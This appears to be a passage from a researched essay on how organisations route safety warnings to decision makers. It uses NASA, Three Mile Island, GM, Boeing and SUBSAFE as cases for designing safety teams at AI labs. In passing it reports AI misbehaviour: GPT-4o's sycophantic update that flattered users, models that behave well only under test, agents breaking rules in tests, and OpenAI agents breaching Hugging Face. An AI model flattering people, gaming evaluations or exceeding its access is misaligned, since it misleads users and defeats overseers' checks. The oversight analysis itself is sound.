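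The engineers faced a difficulty similar to Boisjoly's. *Mission management team hardly discussed foam strike* (Spaceflight Now, 2003) quotes transcripts of the managers' meetings, which show that Ham and other leaders had little data but did not believe foam could make a catastrophic hole in the wing. Managers who held that view had little reason to order pictures, and without pictures the engineers had little chance of changing their minds.

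Earlier flights had encouraged this confidence. In October 2002, foam had come off the same part of another shuttle's tank. The board found that managers had, for the first time, classed such a loss as an "action" instead of the more serious "in-flight anomaly". At the next flight's review, managers accepted with little question the argument that it was safe to fly.

They were also short of time. NASA had promised to complete the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Some senior managers firmly denied to the board that the schedule pressure was excessive, but staff described a strong push to keep the date, and the board found the staff more convincing. If those managers believed what they said, then news of the pressure had not reached them either.

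The similarity to Challenger is striking, but it isn't wholly independent support for Vaughan's account. She largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that gives this historical explanation, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. NASA later tried to reduce its dependence on the chain of command by giving technical authority to engineers outside the shuttle programme.

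### What carries over to AI labs

An AI lab usually has fewer layers than NASA had. A warning from Boisjoly would normally have gone to Lund and Thiokol's program manager, then to Mulloy, Reinartz and Aldrich, before it reached headquarters. At OpenAI, two employees could e-mail top executives directly. A shorter chain probably loses fewer caveats, but it may not be enough to get a warning to the top. The Challenger teleconference let the engineers skip several handovers and speak to Reinartz themselves, and the warning still went no further than him.

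Speed can also help, because AI labs can often gather more evidence quickly. NASA's engineers had years to study the O-rings and still lacked the data they needed on how cold affected them. A red-teamer who got six bad answers from twenty prompts could run two hundred more overnight. A manager who asks her for numbers is therefore more reasonable than the one who asked Boisjoly, as long as he gives her the time and computing power to get them. Some dangers, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, are much harder to measure this way.

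Fast cycles may also make problems seem normal sooner. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. A lab can run that many tests in a day, and if agents break a minor rule in each one without doing harm, staff may soon stop reporting the violations. OpenAI's on-call advice in June 2026 to let a test continue could be an early sign of this, but one decision does not show a trend.

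Thiokol's position with NASA resembled that of an outside tester who hopes for more work from a developer. But Thiokol had more power than most testers do. Hardy said he would not launch against its advice, so its managers could have stopped the flight by repeating what their engineers had told them. A contract red-teamer has no such power unless the developer has agreed to it in advance.

Labs could require the people who want to launch to prove that it is safe, which was the normal NASA practice abandoned that night. For example, a developer might decide, months before a launch, that the chatbot will refuse questions about pathogens in each language until someone shows that the filter works in that language. The red-teamer would then no longer have to prove that her six answers were dangerous.

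Labs could also require managers to report serious disagreements even after resolving them. Mulloy didn't tell Aldrich about the seals because he thought the argument was over. If the language and biology teams spend two hours arguing about Yoruba and agree that the gap is minor, the executive should still hear that they argued and what the losing side thought. This would give her more to read, so the rule would have to be limited to dangers as serious as pathogens.

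## Do liaison roles and joint review groups carry findings between teams?

It would usually be quicker for the language team to ask the biologists directly about the gap in the Yoruba safeguard than to send it up to a manager who oversees both teams and wait for her to pass it down. Galbraith ranked the ways teams can deal with each other directly, from a conversation that takes almost no effort to a structure that gives some staff two bosses. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

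| Arrangement | How it works | Example in an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | Two people who share a problem talk to each other | A language specialist calls a biologist about the six Yoruba answers |
| Liaison role | Someone has the job of carrying information between two units | A safeguard engineer attends the biology team's weekly meeting and reports back |
| Task force | People from several teams work on one problem and then disband | Linguists, biologists and engineers spend a week repairing the filter for languages other than English |
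| Standing team | A permanent group handles a problem that keeps coming back | A joint group reviews serious findings every Tuesday |
| Integrating role | Someone coordinates several teams without being their boss | A safety lead gets the teams to agree on what to fix before a launch |
| Matrix | Some staff report to two managers | A biologist reports to the head of biological safety and to the head of the chatbot |

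A phone call works only if the caller knows whom to call, and a contractor often doesn't. A liaison knows both teams but can serve only a few teams. Permanent groups take more time, since eight people who meet for two hours every week use 16 hours of work even when there is nothing serious to discuss. In a matrix structure, a biologist reports to two managers, who may give her conflicting orders in launch week. Galbraith expected companies to keep the simpler arrangements when they added more demanding ones.

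Corporate Research Forum's *The Lateral Organisation* (2019) presents a later version of his list, which starts with informal networks and includes formal processes for moving information and decisions through a company. One multinational has an informal network of 60 analytics experts around the world who contribute to each other's projects. An AI lab could form a similar network of staff who speak languages its testers don't.

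An integrator normally has to persuade people, and whether persuasion is enough depends partly on who the integrator is. In his 1974 article, Galbraith also described a stronger version of the role, in which the coordinator has some formal power, such as a say over budgets.

### What made integrators effective

Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School studied this question in *Organization and Environment* (1967). They compared six companies that made plastics, two that made packaged foods and two that made standard containers. Plastics was the least predictable business and containers the most.

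Lawrence and Lorsch used interviews and questionnaires to measure how much each company's departments differed in goals, time horizons and ways of working, which they called differentiation. They also measured integration, or how well departments that depended on one another worked together. Differences between departments are useful, because a research chemist who thinks like a salesman will probably do worse research, but they also make it harder for departments to agree. The most successful plastics companies had very different departments that still cooperated well.

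The successful companies achieved this in different ways. The better container company relied mainly on its hierarchy and on direct contact between managers. The better food company added individual integrators and temporary teams, and the best plastics companies had permanent teams and a department for integration.

Effective integrators had an outlook about halfway between those of the departments they linked, so neither side saw them as the other's agent. Colleagues listened to them because of their knowledge rather than their rank. The integrators believed their superiors judged them on the overall result. In the companies that did well, people worked through disagreements openly instead of smoothing them over or letting the stronger side win. An AI lab that gives the liaison job to a junior project manager whose main task is to keep the launch on schedule would ignore nearly all of this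 advice.

Lawrence and Lorsch studied only ten companies, and they judged success by measures such as profits, sales and new products, not by how many warnings someone acted on. In 1973, Henry Tosi, Ramon Aldag and Ronald Storey found that Lawrence and Lorsch's uncertainty questionnaire agreed poorly with objective measures of how much companies' markets and technology fluctuated. Their finding weakens the claim that unpredictable businesses need elaborate integration more than it weakens the description of a good integrator.

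### The question that Plant Integration left open

Babcock & Wilcox designed the reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In August 1978, one of the company's departments asked another unit, called Plant Integration, to settle a disagreement about safety.

The disagreement went back to an incident in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same company. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The pressure fell, but the water level rose in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure. The operators apparently took the rising level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, and cut back the emergency pumps. The incident did no serious harm because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

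In February 1978, Bert Dunn, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could well have uncovered the reactor's core and damaged the fuel. He wanted the company to tell operators to leave the pumps running until they knew the water was safely below its boiling point.

The Nuclear Service department, which dealt with the plants, did not pass this on. Its staff worried that pumping for too long would fill the system completely and damage it. Donald Hallman of Nuclear Service then wrote to Plant Integration, described both dangers and asked it to decide how operators should use the pumps. Nearly eight months later, the plants had still received no new instructions.

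On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators cut the emergency pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and much of the core was without water for long periods. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not cut the flow, even with the valve stuck open.

Hallman had asked a sensible question. Two departments saw different dangers, and he took the matter to a unit that could consider both. But nobody had a deadline for answering him, and operators kept following the old instructions while he waited.

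Other warnings also failed to produce a notice to the plants. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator, had pointed out the likely mistake in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had sent his own analysis to Babcock & Wilcox, the regulator and an advisory committee on reactor safety. People in three organizations had understood the danger more than a year before the accident. Relief valves had also stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox's plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers.

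Clearer instructions might not have been enough. The commission found that the operators were poorly trained and that a misleading indicator light led them to believe the valve had closed. Still, Dunn's advice concerned the action that turned a minor incident into a major accident.

### General Motors and its many committees

In the 2000s, General Motors sold small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knee or a heavy key ring could turn the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM left the cars on the road for more than a decade before it began recalling them in 2014. It linked 13 deaths to the fault at the time, and its compensation fund later accepted 124 death claims.

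GM had a joint review group that should have been good at catching this sort of problem. The Vehicle and Process Integration Review brought together engineers from different vehicle systems so that they could recognize when a fault in one affected another (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). In March 2005, GM staff presented this committee with two possible "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch.

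Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom GM's board hired to investigate, found that the engineers working on the problem in 2004 and 2005 knew the car could stall. They did not understand that moving the key to "accessory" also disabled the airbags, he told the US Senate (Valukas, 2014, *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*). They thought of a stall as an inconvenience because drivers could still steer, so the committees debated whether a repair was worth the money. A member of the US House of Representatives later quoted GM's conclusion that none of the solutions was "an acceptable business case". Weighing the cost of a repair is a normal way to decide about an inconvenience, so the serious mistake came earlier, when the engineers classified the problem.

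At least one GM employee correctly classified a similar fault as a safety problem. *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's record of a 2014 hearing, includes an e-mail she wrote in October 2005. She had hit a pothole at 45 miles per hour in a Chevrolet Impala, and the car shut off, forcing the driver behind to swerve around her. She called this a serious safety problem and wrote that she was "thinking big recall". GM recalled that model almost nine years later.

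According to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), Valukas wrote that the Cobalt's switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees". GM's staff called it the "GM nod" when everyone on a committee agreed to a plan and then left the room with no intention of carrying it out. They called it the "GM salute" when people crossed their arms and pointed outwards to show that the responsibility belonged to somebody else.

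GM eventually assigned one engineer to track crashes in which the airbags had failed, after its product investigators declined to investigate. Valukas told the House committee that this engineer gathered information for years and that nothing else happened until 2009. Another engineer had approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing its part number, so investigators could not understand why newer cars had a different accident record. In 2013, an expert working for a victim's family took two switches apart and compared them. GM took another ten months to order a recall.

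World Socialist Web Site (2014) argues that GM deliberately set up this structure to shield its top managers. It quotes Valukas's findings that "no single person owned any decision" and that committees rarely kept minutes. Valukas found no cover-up. His client was GM's board, which calls for some caution, but his team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected 41 million documents. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that Laura Christian, whose daughter died in a Cobalt, still doubted that top executives did not know of the problem until the end of 2013. Muddled committees would explain why the executives did not know, but would also make it hard to show that they did.

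GM's remedy included a new vice president for global vehicle safety, a senior lawyer to help information move between departments, and 35 more investigators. The vice president was probably the most useful addition, because the company already had plenty of places to discuss safety problems.

### The update that felt slightly off

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

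OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that before the update launched, the company's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, a live comparison of two versions, seemed to like it. But some experienced staff who had talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks" reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

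OpenAI considered delaying the update because of these doubts but decided to launch it. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results outweigh the testers' "vibe checks". OpenAI also called the launch the wrong decision. But testers' sense that a model is "slightly off" is weak evidence for delaying a release, and OpenAI has not published how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. There may have been several such cases, since OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

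Better contact between teams might have made the evidence stronger. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and mirroring, but their work was not yet part of the launch process, and the company had no launch evaluation for sycophancy. A tester with a vague worry about tone could have shown a few conversations to one of these researchers, who might have recognized the pattern and designed a quick test. The decision maker would then have had a measurement to weigh against the A/B results.

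A joint review of the training changes might also have helped. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

After the rollback, OpenAI announced that it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems could block a release, even if nobody could measure them precisely and the A/B results were good. The company also added evaluations for sycophancy and planned to let some volunteers try certain models early. These were promises about future launches, but OpenAI has since gone further with the alignment evaluation that can block staff use of GPT-6 Astra.

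### Advice, vetoes and deadlock

Under OpenAI's old process, a failed safety evaluation could stop a launch, while the people doing vibe checks could only give an opinion. An adviser has to convince the decision maker that a launch is dangerous, but if a group can block the launch, the people who want to go ahead have to convince the group that it is safe. The difference matters most for findings that are hard to measure, as both the GPT-4o testers and Boisjoly discovered.

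OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that leadership can reject, while OpenAI and Microsoft created a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve some releases. There is little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 about how well such groups carry findings between teams, and even less about liaison roles. Developers' frameworks describe what a committee should do but don't report how many findings it has received, how long it took to respond or how often it changed a launch. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is unusually candid, but it leaves out who made the final decision and whether the testers who had doubts got a chance to argue with that person.

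The older cases suggest that a veto does not always favour caution. Nuclear Service in effect vetoed Dunn's instructions, and did so for a safety reason. The outcome then depended on what happened during the disagreement. Babcock & Wilcox kept the old instructions in force, and GM left the cars on the road. A company that creates a joint group should decide in advance what happens if its members can't agree, and choose the option that does the least damage if the warning is right.

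A veto can also make people less forthcoming. If calling a problem "serious" can make a product team miss its launch date, the team has a reason to use a milder word or to bring the problem to the group later. A group that blocked every update that felt slightly off would hold back many good ones, and executives would soon look for ways around it. It makes more sense to respond to a vague doubt with a short delay and a specific test than to cancel the release.

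### An owner, a deadline and a recorded answer

In 1985, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann published a model that helps explain the GM salute. In his "volunteer's dilemma", everyone in a group benefits if at least one member does an unpleasant job, but each would prefer someone else to do it.

Suppose a review group has *n* members. Each member gains *b* if someone follows up the Yoruba finding, but whoever does it spends effort worth *c* and so gains only *b* − *c*. If each member leaves it to the others with probability *q*, a member who does nothing gains *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹) on average, because they get *b* unless all the others do nothing too. In equilibrium the two choices are equally attractive, so *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody acts is *q*ⁿ, or (*c*/*b*) raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1).

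If the burden of doing the job is a fifth of its benefit, a group of two leaves it undone 4% of the time, a group of six 14% and a group of twelve 17%. One person with sole responsibility would always do it, because the benefit exceeds the burden.

Experiments support only part of the model. In 2017, Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as Diekmann predicted, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer. A large committee may therefore be more likely to act than the model implies. But the participants knew that their group needed a volunteer, whereas a GM committee could easily assume that another committee was already dealing with the switch.

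Naming an owner removes that excuse. The owner also needs the authority to act, or may end up like the GM engineer who collected crash reports for years.

A deadline would have helped Hallman. Without one, he had no easy way to tell whether Plant Integration was still studying his question or had forgotten it. If he had been able to set a date in September 1978, and an unanswered question had automatically gone to a more senior manager, the company would have had six months left to write to the plants. In an AI lab, the deadline has to fall before the launch, and the launch should wait if the person responsible for answering misses it.

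The owner should also record the answer and the reasons for it. If GM's engineers had written "we accept this because drivers can still steer and the airbags still work", a colleague who knew the airbag system could have corrected them. A record of the 2006 change to the switch would have saved later investigators years of confusion.

An owner can still be wrong. In 2005, a conscientious GM engineer with a deadline would probably have replied on time and in writing that a stall was only an inconvenience. The answer should therefore go back to the person who raised the problem, so that they can object to it, as the woman with the Impala surely would have.

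## Should safety staff sit inside the model team or apart from it?

If a biologist already worked on the chatbot, the language team would hardly need a liaison. A team with its own biologist, linguist and safeguard engineer would be one of Galbraith's self-contained units. It could examine the six Yoruba answers on the day they arrived and repair the filter without another department's help.

Embedded staff also pick up information that nobody would think to send them. A biologist on the chatbot team might hear over lunch that engineers plan to replace the pathogen filter next month, and ask how the new one will handle other languages while it is still easy to change. Her colleague in a separate safety department may not hear about the new filter until the finished model comes up for review.

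The drawback is that an embedded reviewer shares the team's launch date and its boss. If the manager who decides her promotion is also responsible for the launch, she has a reason to agree that the six bad answers are a translation problem, and she may sincerely believe it. A separate reviewer can object with less risk to their career but knows about fewer problems.

Suppose a safety specialist inside the model team notices 80% of serious problems but presses only half of them hard enough to reach a decision maker, while one outside the team notices 45% and presses 90% of those. Each gets about 40% of problems through, so moving staff between the two positions achieves almost nothing. If the company instead protected the embedded specialist well enough that she pressed 80% of what she noticed, 64% of problems would get through. These numbers are invented, but a company should know whether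 its safety staff mostly lack information or mostly lack the freedom to use it.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. Boeing paid and managed these employees, whom it called authorized representatives, but they were supposed to protect the FAA's interests when they reviewed a design. They knew the aircraft far better than most FAA officials did.

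Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on the 737 MAX, published in September 2020, found that Boeing staff decided in 2013 to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed to this. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within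 four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the slow response, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

Boeing later let MCAS move the aircraft's tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Key FAA officials did not learn of the change before they approved the aircraft.

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives. According to the House report, 39% of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show that any of them approved an unsafe part, and "potential" pressure may include some ordinary impatience. But many of these employees felt pressure despite having a formal duty to the regulator, which an AI lab's embedded biologist would not have.

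The committee's majority staff wrote the report, and another review was more favorable to the system. In January 2020, a special committee that advised the US transportation secretary concluded that delegating work to manufacturers was effective, and it opposed abandoning the practice. Airliners had become very safe while the FAA relied on it. Still, the 2012 test suggests that placing safety staff close to the work is not enough, because the representatives had the information and did not pass it on.

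### SUBSAFE and its three authorities

The US Navy separates its submarine safety staff from the people who build submarines. USS Thresher sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe had probably failed and flooded the engine room, and that the crew had been unable to surface. Later that year the Navy started its SUBSAFE programme, which aims only to keep water out and to make sure a submarine can surface if water gets in.

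SUBSAFE divides responsibility among three authorities:

- The programme manager runs the project and answers for its cost and schedule.
- The technical authority sets the standard and decides which designs meet it.
- The compliance office checks that the finished submarine matches the approved design.

The programme manager can choose among the designs that the technical authority accepts, but cannot relax the standard to save a month. The compliance office requires a measurement or test record for each critical part and does not accept an engineer's assurance instead.

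If a red-teamer got dangerous answers from a chatbot to six of twenty questions about pathogens in Yoruba, the launch manager could choose between repairing the filter and blocking such questions. Biologists outside the model team would already have set the limit on dangerous answers, and someone else would compare the red-teamer's result with it.

A Navy admiral told Congress in 2003 that the service had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since 1963 it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had not certified Scorpion under SUBSAFE, its submarine safety program, and has never lost a submarine that it had certified.

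The comparison makes the programme look somewhat more effective than it was, because many of the 16 were primitive boats from the first decades of submarine design. Between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three: Cochino in 1949 after a battery fire, Stickleback in 1958 after a collision, and Thresher. At that rate, it would have lost about ten more by 2026. Losing one is still a large improvement, but SUBSAFE can't explain all of it, because it was not designed to prevent fires or collisions. The Navy also improved its designs and training over the same period, and later operated fewer submarines. It is hard to say how much the separation of authorities contributed, because there is no similar navy without SUBSAFE to compare against.

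An AI lab would also find SUBSAFE hard to copy. The Navy's technical authority can set a standard for a pipe because engineers understand pipes, and the standard stays useful for decades. Researchers agree much less about how to measure whether a model will help someone make a pathogen. Without a good standard, a separate authority would have to rely on its own judgement, and it might know less than the model team.

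### How long NASA's technical authority stayed independent

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia wanted NASA to adopt a similar separation. It recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Under this system, Mulloy could not have waived a launch constraint he had imposed himself six times before the Challenger accident.

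In 2005, the task group reviewing NASA's preparations for returning to flight accepted NASA's plan for the new technical authority. NASA's chief engineer gave "warrants" to individual engineers, who could then rule on technical requirements in their field. A year later, NASA replaced the warrants with a looser arrangement, in which engineers with technical authority worked alongside a project but answered to their centre's engineering department.

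The new arrangement kept the engineers closer to the work, but their independence was hard to maintain. In 2017, the US Government Accountability Office examined the division that coordinated NASA's new Moon rocket, crew capsule and launch facilities, and found that some officials held technical authority and programme duties at the same time. Such an official has to weigh safety against cost and schedule without anyone else hearing the argument. NASA had drifted back towards the problem the Columbia board had described, even though the technical authority still existed.

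### The three-lines model

Banks and other large companies often organize risk management in three "lines". The Institute of Internal Auditors published the best-known version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. Operating managers form the first line and are responsible for the risks their work creates. Risk and compliance specialists form the second. They advise and monitor those managers and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors form the third. They check both groups' work and report to the board, so management cannot easily suppress a bad result.

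Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, applied the model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams would be responsible for the risks of their own models, a central risk team would support and challenge them, and internal auditors would check whether the arrangement worked. He argued that this could reveal risks nobody was covering and help the board oversee management. He made the case for the auditors in more detail in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) similarly proposes separate roles for making decisions, challenging them and auditing them.

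Under the model, a company would have both embedded and separate safety staff. In the Yoruba case, the chatbot team would have to test its filter in every supported language. The risk team would ask to see the results, and an auditor might later notice that nobody had asked about Yoruba.

Banks used the "three lines of defence" model before the 2008 financial crisis, and it did not protect them. In 2013, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the model appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had become blurred and that risk and compliance staff had lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, added that second-line staff often lacked independence and expertise. An AI lab could easily repeat these mistakes, since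 the people who best understand a new AI model are usually those who built it, and few auditors could tell whether a biology evaluation was any good.

Schuett acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence that the model works. His argument shows more convincingly that a lab has left a job undone than that three departments will do it well. Managers may also check their own work less carefully if they expect the auditors to catch their mistakes.

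### OpenAI's repeated reorganizations

OpenAI has moved its safety staff several times. Business Insider reported the closure of two safety teams in 2024, and Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* describes some of the later changes.

| Date | Team or group | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment, which studied the risks of AI far more capable than people | OpenAI dissolved it after both its leaders left |
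| October 2024 | AGI Readiness, which advised on preparing for highly capable AI | OpenAI disbanded it and spread its members across the company |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | OpenAI disbanded it, and its leader became "chief futurist" |
| July 2026 | Safety teams under the head of safety systems | OpenAI placed them under a vice president of research and safety |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it, which OpenAI denies |

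OpenAI's July merger is the clearest case of a company choosing to embed its safety staff. Zeff reported in Wired that chief research officer Mark Chen told staff the company was training models at a much faster pace and releasing them more often, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Mia Glaese, already head of alignment and a vice president of research, would now run both research and safety. Chen told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

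This reasoning resembles Galbraith's. When releases come faster, a separate department has less time to learn about a model and send back its concerns, so it makes sense to move safety staff closer to the model team. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2024, when it said it was integrating the Superalignment team's work more deeply into its research.

Critics doubt that embedding gives safety staff more influence. Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, said as he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*). Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead for the second time in less than two years. The repeat suggests that embedding did not solve the coordination problem the first time, although the company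 had also grown a great deal and sped up its releases since then.

Much depends on how Glaese uses her position. Someone who runs both research and safety can order a change to training without negotiating with another department. But she also has to settle conflicts between the two privately, as NASA officials with dual roles did. If research and safety had separate heads, a disagreement between them would probably reach someone above them both.

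The Preparedness dispute is partly about what counts as a team. OpenAI told Constantin that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had described a similar arrangement, with someone in an existing team responsible for each subject, and said the company called the change streamlining ahead of its stock market listing. Constantin objected that no single team now had an overall view of the risks. Jain can still combine the three leaders' findings, but she has to do so alongside her other work as an executive. The small, interacting failures that Perrow described would be easier to miss if the cybersecurity and biology staff each saw only the findings in their own subject.

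OpenAI also lost people who knew whom to call when it made these changes. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left as part of the July merger. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists three other departures that summer: the head of ethics, the former head of mission alignment and a former leader of safety teams. News of the merger broke on 10 July, the day before OpenAI's agents began breaching Hugging Face. There is no public evidence that the reorganization slowed the response, but any confusion among staff about who their boss was would have made responding harder.

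### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has kept some of its testers outside the teams that train its models. Its Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous capabilities such as hacking, belonged to the policy department until March 2026, when the company moved it into the Anthropic Institute, a new group under co-founder Jack Clark that studies AI's effects on society and informs the public about them. This arrangement gives the testers a boss who isn't responsible for releasing models. It could also make their work less useful to the people who release them, unless the testers stay in close contact with the training teams.

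Anthropic's most important safety post was less separate from the model team. In October 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, to serve as its Responsible Scaling Officer as well. Kaplan was well placed to understand the evidence about a new model, but he also had a large stake in the research behind it. The Government Accountability Office would probably have objected if a NASA official had held two comparable jobs.

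Anthropic has an internal team, Alignment Stress-Testing, whose job is to look for flaws in the company's own alignment methods and evaluations. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, along with reviews by this team and by METR. Both reviewers broadly accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but criticized parts of the argument.

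Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Sharma gave no specific example, so it is hard to say whether a different reporting line would have helped.

Google moved its responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind in April 2024. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said this would bring them closer to where the company builds its models. But according to Google DeepMind's 2025 report on the Gemini 2.5 models, staff outside the model team also run "assurance evaluations" to inform decisions about release. The model team runs its own safety tests during development. It receives the main findings of the assurance evaluations but not the individual prompts, so it can't train the model to pass them.

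This protects the test but makes problems harder to fix. If Google DeepMind's separate testers found the gap in Yoruba, the model team might learn only that the filter was weak in some languages, and its engineers would have to find the failing prompts themselves. That extra work seems reasonable in exchange for a reliable final test, as long as the embedded testers have already caught most of the problems.

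### Embedded staff with a different boss

A company can also place safety staff in the model team and let someone outside it decide their pay and promotion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar arrangement for its resident inspectors, who work full-time at nuclear plants. They can walk into the control room and talk to operators every day, but the commission employs them and limits how long they stay at one plant, normally to seven years. An AI lab might seat a biologist with the chatbot engineers, have the head of biological safety review her performance, and move her to another product after two years. The lab would lose some of her knowledge of the chatbot when she moved.

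Boeing's later experience suggests that such protection has to be thorough. A law passed in December 2020 required the FAA to approve new authorized representatives and banned interference with their work, and Boeing also changed how it managed them. In February 2024, an FAA-appointed expert panel found that these changes had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, particularly in decisions about salaries and who would lose work first in a downturn.

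OpenAI has proposed combining the two arrangements for training runs. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the company's September 2026 guidelines, a training team first writes its argument that a run is safe. Someone else then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a "dissent report", to which the training team must reply. A panel that includes a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist reviews the case, and each of them can veto the run. OpenAI also wants to count safety in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for training.

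The dissent report addresses a weakness of embedded staff, because someone assigned to find fault doesn't have to volunteer as the troublemaker. The veto is a little less independent than it looks, because under the July structure the head of safety reported to Glaese, so she might have to block a run that her own boss wanted. OpenAI describes the guidelines as early and expects them to change. It has not published a dissent report, so outsiders can't judge how frank the reports are.

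Outside assessors are further from the company's control. In its November pilot, OpenAI brought in staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The rules provide for a secure workspace on site, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and a way to resolve disputes. Like resident inspectors, these assessors work for employers that do not depend on the launch.

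How much the assessors learn will depend on their access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors. But he agreed with the researchers who spoke to NPR that the pilot did not provide the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September, after a similar pledge by Anthropic. He hoped OpenAI would follow the pilot with something stronger.

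Outside assessors also need employees who are willing to explain things to them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, the three say they acted within the company's norms and that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side, but its request for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organizations is sensible whoever is right about the firings. An employee who can't tell what is allowed will probably tell an assessor as little as possible.

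## How much spare time and capacity does a finding need?

Even a safety reviewer who answers to someone outside the chatbot team needs time to read the Yoruba report. Galbraith called spare time and resources "slack". In launch week, the finding needs several kinds at once: a reviewer with free hours, computing power to repeat the test, days between the last result and the launch, and room in the budget for a delay.

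One kind of slack is often useless without another. Six bad answers out of twenty suggest that the filter fails 30% of the time, but with so few prompts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54% (a 95% confidence interval). If engineers ran 200 prompts overnight and got 60 bad answers, the range would shrink to between 24% and 37%. Somebody who reads Yoruba and knows some biology would then have to judge 200 answers, which would take almost 17 hours at five minutes each.

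### A queue for one reviewing team

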